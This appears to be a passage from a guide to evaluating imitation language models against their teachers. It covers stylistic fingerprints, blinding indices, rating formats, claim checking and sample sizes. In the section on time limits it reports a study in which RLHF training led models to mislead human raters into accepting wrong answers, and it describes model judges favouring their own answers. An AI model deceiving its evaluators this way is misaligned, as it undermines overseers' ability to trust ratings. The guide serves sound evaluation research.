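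Models also have recognizable habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It correctly identified which model wrote a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Characteristic words and phrases included "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o and "according to the text" for Claude. The researchers then altered the answers to find out which features made the model identifiable.

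| What the classifier received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, no punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as bold text and bullet points | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

No human rater studies 10,000 answers per model, so these figures show what information the text contains rather than what people notice. But a classifier for four smaller models still reached 40% accuracy with ten training examples, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day has seen far more than ten of its answers.

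Imitation makes models harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models from different companies on the same ChatGPT conversations. This reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They did not test whether the classifier could tell either fine-tuned model from ChatGPT.

Copies also inherit sentence patterns. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared wording did not reliably identify a model's teacher, but that students reused their teacher's typical sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, verb. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports the same for newer models. A rater who knows ChatGPT's style may therefore attribute both answers to ChatGPT. The blinding would then hold partly because of the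 copied style, which also makes the copy's errors hard to notice.

### Removing names and rewriting answers

Direct clues to which model wrote an answer are easy to remove. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* removed model names and formatting and set all answers in one font before three cancer specialists rated them. None of the specialists reported recognizing a model. This is weaker evidence that the blinding worked than asking them to guess which model wrote each answer, because a rater may have a suspicion and not mention it.

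Even this much editing can remove content that affects a rater's score. *AI in the Hot Seat* had a cardiologist delete disclaimers and conversational filler but leave the clinical content alone. Yet one psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study gave high marks only to answers that reminded users they were talking to an AI. If an answer says "As an AI made by OpenAI, I can't examine you", the evaluator should delete "made by OpenAI" and keep the rest.

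Formatting raises a similar problem. Numbered steps make an answer more useful to someone replacing a fuse, so evaluators measuring usefulness should keep both models' lists and headings and display them in the same font and spacing. Plain text is safer when they are measuring factual content.

Having a language model rewrite both answers in one style goes further, but the classifier still identified the source of 91.4% of paraphrased answers, because the models' answers also differ in content. Summaries hid the source better, but they leave out details that an expert would check.

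With a model judge, full rewriting can backfire. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer questions about long stories and articles and then judge pairs of answers. Every question had a known correct option, so the researchers could count how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a rival's correct one. When another model replaced two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge recognized its answer less often and made this mistake less often. Human raters checked 500 examples and found no change in quality.

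Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected the bias to shrink further, but it grew. With the difference in style gone, the judge apparently favoured the answer it agreed with, which was its own. The synonym result suggests that small edits by an unrelated model are safer than a complete rewrite by the judge, though it does not show how to make a judge fair to an imitation model.

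A rewriting model can also correct or blur the errors that the evaluation is meant to find. For example, the imitation model's answer about REINFORCE contradicts itself about the policy and the actor. A rewriting model that can explain REINFORCE correctly might resolve the contradiction while smoothing the prose, and it would then be rating its own correction. Such corrections would help the imitation model more than the teacher, because the imitation model makes more errors.

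An evaluator who has answers rewritten to hide their style should have a specialist compare a sample with the originals, claim by claim. The specialist should look for missing caveats, vaguer numbers and corrected errors. If the budget allows, one group of raters can rate the originals and a similar group the rewritten versions. If the imitation model scores much lower after a faithful rewrite, its style was probably raising its ratings.

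### Checking the blinding with Bang's index

After the last verdict, the evaluator can ask raters which answer they think came from the teacher, with "don't know" as an option. Asking earlier would tell them that the source matters. Clinical researchers summarize such guesses with Bang's blinding index:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses, including "don't know".

If 45 raters guess correctly, 35 guess wrongly and 20 say they don't know, the index is (45 − 35) / 100 = 0.10. It is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and about 0 if people guess at random. It is also 0 if everyone says "don't know". The usual way of writing the formula divides by zero in that case, as *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* points out, but the version above does not.

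There is no natural threshold for successful blinding. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network* accepts anything up to 0.30. Sample size matters too. With 100 independent responses, the 95% confidence interval around a value of 0.10 runs from about −0.07 to 0.27, so the blinding may have held perfectly or failed by the stricter 0.2 limit.

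"Don't know" is also ambiguous. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* notes that people who have a suspicion may still choose it out of caution. The evaluator can then ask anyone who chose it for their best guess and report both results.

When raters see one answer at a time, the evaluator needs a separate index for each model. Suppose raters can't tell the models apart but guess "teacher" 70% of the time because the answers sound professional. The index is then 0.40 for the teacher's answers and −0.40 for the imitation model's. An evaluator who looked only at the teacher's answers might wrongly conclude that the blinding had failed. If raters recognized both models, both indices would be positive. Pairwise comparison with random order avoids this problem because each pair contains one answer from each model.

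An average across raters can hide one who has worked out the answer. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back* reports overall values of 0.09 and −0.10 for its three assessors in the treatment and control groups. One assessor always answered "I do not know", while another had values of 0.27 and −0.23, probably because they tended to guess "treatment". A rater's individual value is uncertain when they make few guesses, but a very high one is worth following up.

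#### When guesses follow quality

A high index doesn't prove that raters recognized a model, because people also guess from how much they like a work. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which over 11,000 people judged whether 50 pictures were made by humans or AI. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when others judged the same pictures. The pattern was about as strong for AI-made favourites. It also appeared in an experiment in which readers rated poems before guessing their origin.

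People may like a work more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they like it. Chen and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Guesses about who made a work can be misleading. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the AI's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet tended to assume that the more readable text was by a person.

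Raters of an imitation model may likewise assume that the better answer came from the famous teacher model. If they prefer the teacher's answer in 60 of 100 pairs and always guess that their preferred answer is the teacher's, the index is (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.20. By the stricter convention, the blinding has failed, even though the raters based their guesses only on quality.

To separate recognition from quality, the evaluator can calculate the index for pairs in which independent experts found the two answers equally good, such as two birthday messages. If raters still guess correctly much more often than wrongly, they are probably using style or some other clue. Raters' reasons also help distinguish the two, since "It began with 'Certainly!'" suggests that they recognized a habit, while "it got the dose right" suggests that they judged quality.

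### Authors as raters

People who built one of the models are hard to blind. They know what the study is meant to show, and they may have read enough of their model's answers to recognize new ones. The model names were hidden from Alpaca's five student authors when they rated answers, but this did not address either problem.

*Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (Ahmadi, Shi and Banad, 2026) describes a system that chooses which mood-survey questions to ask next and when to ask them. The only expert who reviewed its output was a co-author who knew the study's aims and had helped choose the criteria. The researchers state that they "do not claim a blinded expert comparison", because their records don't show that the reviewer saw unlabelled answers in random order.

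The reviewer preferred the new system's response in 15 of the 20 comparisons that were not ties. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 89%. On the automatic measures, the system did no better than simpler versions. For choice of questions, the statistical model that proposes them scored 0.852 on its own and 0.832 when the language model made the final choice. The reviewer may have liked the language model's explanations, which those measures ignore, or may have expected the new system to be better. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore call the review formative, meaning that it guided development and did not validate the result.

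Authors can still help find errors, because anyone can check an error once an author has identified it and cited a source. But outsiders should judge the answers in the main comparison. If authors have to take part, a colleague who does not rate should prepare the pairs and keep the key until all verdicts are in. Outsiders with similar expertise should then rate a sample of the same pairs. If the authors prefer their own model in 50 of 100 pairs and the outsiders prefer it in only 35, the paper should report both figures and base its conclusion on the outsiders' verdicts.

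## Rating formats: overall preference, separate scores, marked errors and checked claims

After choosing the raters and hiding the models' names, an evaluator still has to decide what the raters will record. Raters can pick the better answer, score several qualities, mark each error or check each claim against a source. Some of these formats rely on what raters already know, while others provide some of the knowledge they lack.

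### One answer in four formats

Suppose someone asks how geologists date a stalagmite with uranium and when the method fails. An imitation model replies:

Dripping water carries dissolved uranium into the stalagmite, where it slowly decays into thorium. The more thorium a layer contains relative to its uranium, the older it is. The method works up to about 50,000 years. It fails when the stalagmite contains mud, because mud absorbs uranium.

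The first two sentences are right. The age limit is wrong, because the method reaches back several hundred thousand years. Mud does cause trouble, but the reason is that it brings in its own thorium, which makes the layer look too old. The answer also omits that water can later wash uranium out of the stalagmite, which distorts the age. A geologist might record the following.

| Format | What the geologist records | Minutes per answer |
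|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | The teacher's answer is better | 1 |
| Separate scores out of 5 | Accuracy 2, completeness 3, clarity 5 | 2 |
| Marked errors | Two major errors (the age limit, the reason mud matters) and one minor omission | 5 |
| Checked claims | 4 of 6 claims supported | 4 to 12 |

The six claims are that dripping water carries uranium into the stalagmite, that uranium decays into thorium, that more thorium means greater age, that the method reaches about 50,000 years, that mud makes it fail, and that mud does so by absorbing uranium.

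The one minute for a preference is based on the pace of the graduates in Wu and Aji's study, who took about two minutes per pair. The times for separate scores and marked errors are guesses. The last row uses times from *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), whose raters took a median of 41 seconds per statement overall but nearly two minutes for each of the first five, while they were getting to know the material.

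The preference takes the least time but doesn't include a reason. The accuracy score shows that something is wrong, but not where. Only the marked errors include the omission, because a claim check covers only what the answer states. The claim check also gives every claim equal weight, even though the wrong age limit might lead a reader to rule out the method for most of the stalagmites it can date.

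### Professional translators who marked errors

Google researchers tested how much raters and formats change a ranking in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took translations from a 2020 competition and added ones by people, which gave them ten versions of each text from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. Six professional translators per language pair saw whole documents and marked every error, up to five per segment (usually a sentence). They labelled each error as major, minor or a matter of taste. The score for a segment was

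error points = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors.

Matters of taste added no points, and a segment too garbled to mark added 25. Under this formula the stalagmite answer would get 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 points. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it kept the ranking stable while still separating the systems. The weight doesn't measure harm, so an evaluator of medical answers should not assume that a dangerous dose is only five times as bad as a clumsy phrase.

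The competition had already collected crowd ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, the researchers also had crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals rate the same translations from 0 to 6. The table shows six of the ten Chinese-to-English versions.

| Translation | Crowd, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
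| Human B | 9th of 9 | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans | 1st | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP | 8th | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| DiDi NLP | 2nd | 4.91 (9th) | 3.95 (9th) | 5.48 (9th) |
| Online-B | 5th | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

In the competition, the crowd ranked a human translation last, but professionals who marked errors ranked both human translations at the top by a wide margin. DiDi NLP fell from second in the crowd's ranking to ninth in the professionals' ranking.

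#### Expertise or format?

Most of this change seems to come from expertise. Crowdworkers and professionals both used the 0–6 scale and could see the whole document. On average, the crowd rated the human translations 0.05 points above the machine ones, and the professionals rated them 0.34 points above. The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave only one, but extra ratings mainly reduce noise and would not create a gap this large.

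The format made little difference to the professionals' ranking. Their order on the 0–6 scale matches the order by error points except for one tie, and for German only two neighbouring systems changed places. Different professionals used each format, so the match isn't due to the same people repeating their opinions.

The paper argues that error marking separates close systems better, and cites DiDi NLP and a system by Tencent, which are only 0.04 points apart on the 0–6 scale but 0.29 error points apart in its results table. However, error points also cover a wider range. As a share of the gap between the best and worst machine systems, the two are 29% apart on the 0–6 scale and 35% apart in error points, so error marking separates them only slightly better.

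The two formats agreed much less about individual segments, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.5. The choice of format therefore matters more when an evaluator wants to know which answers are bad, not just which model is worse.

The researchers did not ask crowdworkers to mark errors, so their study can't show whether doing so would have helped people without expertise. There is reason to doubt that it would, because Wu and Aji's crowdworkers barely distinguished true answers from false ones even when asked only about accuracy.

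#### What error marking adds

Error marking shows what the raters objected to. Ranking the systems by major errors alone, or by accuracy errors alone, gave almost the same order as the full score. An evaluator short of time could therefore ask experts to mark only major factual errors, but would need to pilot this on open-ended answers first.

Requiring raters to point to errors may also protect unusual but correct answers. Linguists had reworded one human translation into German as freely as they could. The competition's raters ranked it last of ten, while professionals ranked it above every machine translation in both formats. The researchers think crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. A rater might similarly mark down a correct answer that doesn't look like one from ChatGPT.

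Agreement between raters who marked errors was moderate. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of these raters of about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese, significantly better than for single scores. Raters also differed in strictness. In the Chinese-to-English translations, one found an average of 6.27 error points per segment and another, with a similar workload, found 3.50. If a strict rater marked only the teacher's answers and a lenient one only the imitation model's, the difference in strictness could hide the gap between the models. Each expert should therefore mark both answers to a prompt.

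Marking errors takes longer than giving a score. The translation study *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) used error marking for its main results but single scores from professionals for secondary tests, because those were cheaper and quicker. Marking errors in open-ended answers would probably take even longer, because a geologist who reads the stalagmite answer has no original text to compare it with, as a translator does, and has to remember the facts or look them up.

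### Judging a long answer piece by piece

Raters who give one score to a long text differ in how much they count each fault. To avoid this problem, Krishna and colleagues tested a different format on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Some raters judged how faithful a whole summary was to its source. Others judged whether each clause or short phrase was faithful, and the researchers averaged those judgements. The raters in both formats were freelancers with relevant experience, such as editing or reading research papers, and three people rated each summary.

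| Texts | Spread between raters, whole summary | Spread between raters, piece by piece |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The spread is the standard deviation in points out of 100. Part of the improvement comes from averaging. If chance gives a single yes-or-no judgement a standard deviation of 40 points, the average of 25 such judgements has a standard deviation of 8 points, because independent noise shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements. Averaging helps, but it doesn't correct errors that raters share.

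The summarization systems ranked in the same order under both formats. As with the translators, the finer format made experienced raters' scores more precise but did not change which system won.

At 41 seconds per piece, a rater needs about 17 minutes to judge 25 pieces, so Krishna and colleagues tested having each rater judge a random half. The resulting ranking of summaries still correlated with the ranking from full ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%.

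Sampling works less well for short answers with few errors. If a rater checks three randomly chosen claims of the six in the stalagmite answer, there is a 20% chance of finding both false claims and a 20% chance of finding neither. Krishna and colleagues warn about this problem, although the summaries they studied contained many errors.

### Checking claims against a source

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied the same idea to factual claims. They had language models write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A model split each biography into short claims, and freelancers corrected the list. Other freelancers then compared each relevant claim with Wikipedia. The score for an answer is

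score = supported claims / all claims,

and a model's score is the average over the questions it answered.

ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher, scored 42.5%. For the rarest people, ChatGPT's score fell to 16%. Every model also made more errors later in its answer than at the start, so checking only the first few sentences would make a model look more accurate than it is. Evaluators who check only part of an answer should choose the claims at random.

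Two freelancers checked a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the model. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.7 to 0.9 if each label was as common in this sample as in the whole set. That is higher than the kappas for the panels described earlier, including the experienced professionals in GDPval. But biographies are an easy case, since they consist mostly of names, dates and events that raters can check against Wikipedia.

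Checking each biography cost $4, and the biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims. The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so $4 paid for about 10 to 16 minutes. At that price, checking an imitation model's and ChatGPT's answers to all 255 Berkeley prompts would have cost about $2,000. The group spent $5,000 on crowd ratings for all its models. Many of the answers would have needed sources other than Wikipedia, and some, such as creative writing, would have contained few claims to check.

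#### Imitation models under a claim check

Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which language models split each answer into claims and check them against Wikipedia passages. They used it on 500 more biographies from each of 12 models, including several imitation models. Alpaca and Vicuna were among the best open models but clearly less accurate than ChatGPT. About 40% of the claims from their seven-billion-parameter versions had support in Wikipedia.

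| Model | Questions answered | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 100% | 17.4 |
| Its teacher, text-davinci-003 | 99.8% | 27.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.0% | 45.6 |
| Its teacher, ChatGPT | 84.2% | 37.0 |

Despite their equal scores, the two models made very different numbers of claims. An average Alpaca answer contained about 7 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, while an average Vicuna answer contained about 18 and 27. A reader of Vicuna's biography would therefore learn more but also be misled more often. Min and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model declines to answer and how many claims it makes, alongside the percentage.

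Each imitation model also resembled its teacher in how often it declined to answer. Vicuna sometimes declined, as ChatGPT does, while Alpaca never did. Declining can raise a model's percentage without any gain in knowledge, as it can in short factual tests.

The automatic version is better for comparing models than for judging single claims. For each model in the original test, the best setting came within two percentage points of the human score, but which setting was best differed between models. When ChatGPT checked the claims, most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support.

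#### When claim checking does not apply

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the two steps of splitting and checking, along with the method's three assumptions: that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that statements in the source don't overlap or conflict.

Many answers break at least one of these assumptions. Medical guidelines from two countries may recommend different doses, and a claim about which treatment is best may be debatable. An answer can also get a perfect score while omitting something important. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her removal from the line of succession but never explains how she became queen.

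For these cases, an evaluator can have an expert choose the source and mark in advance which claims would be dangerous if wrong. The expert should also list what a correct answer must contain, as the makers of some factual tests do, so that omissions count against the answer.

### Time limits and tools

Raters on a tight deadline make many mistakes, even when they are experienced and have the evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text. They had the text and earned more for correct verdicts. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it.

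The researchers tested each model before and after training that rewarded answers people were likely to approve.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before / after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text (3 minutes) | 41–43% / 48–59% | 41–47% / 65–70% |
| Programs (10 minutes) | 31% / 46% | 30% / 48% |

Guessing would have been wrong about half the time, so the freelancers did little better than chance before the extra training and no better than chance, or worse, after it. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which take a quarter of an hour to read. The three-minute limit left raters enough time to search for a passage but not to understand the whole text. Wen and colleagues did not test raters without a limit, so their figures don't show how many of the mistakes came from lack of time.

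#### Highlighted passages

Pointing raters to the relevant part of a source might save time. Krishna and colleagues tested this with 100 statements from summaries, inserting errors into half of them. Raters saw the source with no highlights, with highlights chosen by a program, or with highlights the researchers chose by hand.

| Highlights | Correct verdicts | Median seconds per statement | Median for the first five |
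|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 | 116 |
| By a program | 92% | 48 | 85 |
| By hand | 92% | 40 | 60 |

Even the hand-picked highlights did not make raters more accurate, although at 93% there was little room for improvement. They did speed up the first few verdicts, before raters knew the source. Highlights may be more useful for evaluating an imitation model, because each prompt usually concerns a new subject and the rater has to learn a new source. Raters also said that they needed to read the whole source and that highlights helped least when a statement was false, since no passage supported it.

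#### Search, reference answers and machine critiques

The clearest evidence for giving judges access to sources comes from a model judge. When ChatGPT checked claims in text-davinci-003's biographies from memory, it accepted so many that the score was 82%, almost twice the human figure of 42.5%. When Min and colleagues also gave it passages from Wikipedia, the score fell to 48%. For ChatGPT's own biographies, the passages lowered the score from 90% to 65%, against a human figure of 58%. A fluent false claim is hard to reject without a source, and this also applies to people who don't know the subject, though this experiment did not test them.

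Search helps only if raters have time to use it, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did not have enough. An evaluator who allows search should therefore pay raters by the hour and ask them to cite the page they used to judge each claim.

A reference answer can let a non-expert catch an error that it directly contradicts. If the reference puts the limit of uranium dating at several hundred thousand years, any rater can see that a limit of 50,000 years is wrong. But if the reference doesn't mention mud, a non-expert still can't judge the claim that mud absorbs uranium, and may mark the claim wrong just because the reference omits it.

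A machine-written critique could point out both errors, but it could also invent a third. Wen and colleagues list several methods in which a model criticizes an answer or two models debate it, but note that most studies of these methods did not test them on subtle, misleading errors. A critique also works like a verdict shown in advance. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's labels moved strongly towards them. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to have raters record a verdict before they see the critique, and to let them change it afterwards only if they cite a source.

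### What written reasons can show

A rater's written reason may not show why they preferred an answer, as an experiment by the Cambridge researcher Wenbin Wu (2026) suggests in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked why it was better. In four cases per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

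Workers failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval: 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 workers reported none. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness and had earlier found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

In one pair of answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, a worker chose the one that linked the name to Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

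That worker's reason came entirely from the swapped text, but most reasons did not. Wu used language models to trace where the content of each reason came from and checked the models' classifications by hand.

| Content of the reason | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 9% |
| Matched the answer the worker had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

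Workers clearly defended an answer they had not chosen in about a fifth of cases. In a third of cases, they described the answer they had chosen, although the screen showed another, perhaps because they wrote from memory. Some may have noticed the swap and assumed the website had made a mistake. Later, 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had not reported any at the time.

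The workers may often have had only weak preferences, since they agreed with the existing labels for these pairs just 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People might notice more swaps if one answer were much better, and experts might notice more in their own field, but the experiment tested neither possibility.

In Wu's study, reasons written after swapped choices were no different in length or writing time from other reasons, so a long, fluent explanation doesn't show that the rater chose carefully. A written reason also can't establish what caused a preference. If the Berkeley crowdworkers had written that they preferred the imitation model's answers for their accuracy, style might still have persuaded them. Comparing ratings of original and restyled answers would test this better.

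A rater's reason is more useful for pointing to something in the text than for explaining the rater's preference. If a geologist writes that the age limit should be several hundred thousand years, anyone can check the statement, regardless of why the geologist preferred the other answer. One worker's comment, "Good response. I like it", contains nothing to check. Evaluators should therefore ask raters to copy the sentence that counted most and say what is right or wrong with it, instead of asking why they preferred an answer. They should keep both answers and the recorded choice on the screen.

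### Locking the overall choice

When raters give an overall preference and detailed scores on the same page, each can influence the other. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), a study of synthetic speech with more than 1,900 trained raters and 120,000 comparisons, collected the overall preference first. Raters listened to two recordings and chose one of them, "both good" or "both bad". The software locked that choice before showing six questions about qualities such as clarity, expressiveness and background noise.

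Locking the overall choice was meant to record the listeners' immediate judgement and keep them from adjusting it to fit their detailed scores. Anand and colleagues did not compare this procedure with an unlocked one, so they don't show how much it helps. The lock also protects only the overall choice, and a listener who has already picked a recording may score it generously on everything else.

A statistical model predicted the overall choice from the six scores 86% of the time. The six qualities may have determined the choice, but raters may also have made their scores fit a choice they could no longer change. An evaluator could separate the two effects by having another group of raters answer the detailed questions first.

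Splitting ties into "both good" and "both bad" is useful because an imitation model may often tie with its teacher when both answers are bad, and such ties are weak evidence of whether it has caught up.

For an imitation model, the evaluator can also ask raters for a second overall choice after they have marked errors or checked claims. Suppose raters first prefer the teacher in 50 of 100 pairs and, after checking, in 68. The difference of 18 pairs estimates how much of the gap between the two models raters miss on first impression. The first figure is still useful because ordinary users usually act on their first impression.

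### Matching the format to the rater

Non-experts can use a rating format reliably only if it provides the knowledge needed to make the judgement. Otherwise, the format helps only raters who already know the subject.

| Format | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Suitable for taste and ease of reading | Suitable for weighing errors and omissions together |
| Separate scores | Suitable for clarity and tone, poor for accuracy | Suitable for accuracy if the experts share a standard |
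| Marked errors | Suitable for visible faults such as contradictions | Suitable for factual errors, severity and omissions |
| Claims checked against a supplied source | Suitable if they are careful and have enough time | Needed to choose the source and settle disputed claims |

Translation research provides good evidence for having experts give scores and mark errors. The evidence that non-experts can check claims is weaker, because Min and colleagues used freelancers who were more carefully chosen than ordinary crowdworkers, and measured agreement among them rather than comparing them with specialists. An evaluator should therefore have an expert recheck a sample of claims, including some that the non-experts accepted.

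Experts and lay people also choose different criteria when they write their own. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked both groups to write criteria for answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts wrote about facts and preventing misconceptions, often as soon as they had read the prompt, while lay people wrote about presentation and ease of use. After seeing an answer, both groups based criteria on its features. Experts should therefore write their criteria before reading any answers, because criteria based on the teacher's answer could reward an imitation model simply for producing a similar one.

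For the stalagmite answer, a geologist would first choose a reliable source and list the points a good answer must include. Two careful non-experts could then check the six claims against the source and find the wrong age limit and the wrong explanation of mud. The geologist would judge how serious those errors are and add the missing point about water washing uranium away. Lay readers could say whether the explanation was easy to follow, but their preference should not count as evidence that it was true.

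## How many ratings are needed, and a worked evaluation plan

A careful comparison can still produce a misleading headline figure, and one with too few ratings may miss a real gap between models. Before collecting ratings, an evaluator therefore has to decide which figure to report, how large a gap matters, and how many ratings are needed to detect a gap that size.

### Wins, ties and losses

"Equal or better" adds the ties to the imitation model's wins. Suppose the imitation model and its teacher are equally good, and raters declare a tie in a share t of comparisons. Each model wins half of the rest, so each is "equal or better" in a share of

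t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2.

If a copy is as good as its teacher, raters should judge its output equal or better 50% of the time when there are no ties, and 70% of the time when 40% of comparisons are ties. The Berkeley crowdworkers gave the best imitation model about 70%. But a copy that is far better or far worse than its teacher can also score 70%.

| Ties | Copy wins | Teacher wins | Copy "equal or better" |
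|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 70% |

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30% to 40% of votes in three Chatbot Arena datasets were ties. At that rate, two equally good models would each be rated "equal or better" in 65% to 70% of comparisons.

A tie is also weak evidence that two models are close. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the difference between the two models' overall ratings hardly mattered. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports that ties cluster in close comparisons, so the question isn't settled. But if easy prompts produce ties, a developer can raise a copy's "equal or better" share by adding easy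 prompts.

A small check on an imitation model shows how much the result depends on the counting method. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) took the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. Three non-experts then compared the old and new versions' answers to 150 prompts, blind and in random order. Four model judges compared the same pairs. The check did not include R1, the teacher model.

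| Judge | New version wins | Ties | Old version wins | New "equal or better" | Old "equal or better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 | 90% | 49% |
| Person 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 | 89% | 45% |
| Person 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 92% | 55% |
| Majority of the three people | 76 | 61 | 13 | 91% | 49% |
| Majority of the four models | 95 | 35 | 20 | 87% | 37% |

All three people preferred the new version. Person 3 gave it the fewest wins but the highest "equal or better" share. Person 3's ratings could also be reported as finding the old version equal or better in 55% of cases, although it won 12 comparisons and lost 68. Without ties, the new version won 83% to 85% of comparisons for each person.

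The 150 pairs were enough to show a difference this large, although Weng and colleagues describe the check as small and not statistically powered. The new version won 76 of the 89 majority verdicts that were not ties (85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 91%). It is less clear whether its answers were more accurate, because none of the three raters was a specialist.

### A simple model of missed errors

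A simple model can show how raters' ability to notice errors affects the result. It is illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to data on imitation models. Suppose a share e of the copy's answers contains an error that the teacher's answer lacks, and the two answers are otherwise equally good. Raters notice each such error with probability d, the detection rate, and then choose the teacher. In all other cases they guess. The teacher's share of wins is

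ed + (1 − ed)/2 = 1/2 + ed/2.

If 40% of the copy's answers contain errors (e = 0.4), raters who notice one error in ten prefer the teacher 52% of the time, and raters who notice eight in ten prefer it 66% of the time, even though both groups judge the same answers.

If raters may also declare ties when they notice nothing, the share of ratings the teacher wins changes, but its lead (its wins minus the copy's wins, as a share of all ratings) does not. In this model the lead always equals ed, so it is a better headline figure than "equal or better", provided the report also gives the wins, ties and losses.

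The teacher will make some errors that the copy avoids. If it does so in a share f of pairs, and raters notice those errors as often as they notice the copy's, the lead becomes d(e − f). The formula also does not account for differences in how severe the errors are, or for raters who object to correct statements.

### How many ratings it takes

The number of ratings depends mainly on how far the true result is from 50%. For a comparison without ties, Lee gives the standard approximation

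n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²),

where δ is the distance from 50%, z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. At 5% significance and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so n ≈ 1.96/δ². The next table applies this to the model with e = 0.4.

| Errors noticed | Teacher's share of wins | Independent ratings needed |
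|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | about 4,900 |
| 30% | 56% | 545 |
| 50% | 60% | 196 |
| 80% | 66% | 77 |

Better raters can therefore cost less overall. If a crowd rating costs $1 and an expert rating costs $12, detecting the gap costs about $4,900 with the weakest raters and $924 with the strongest.

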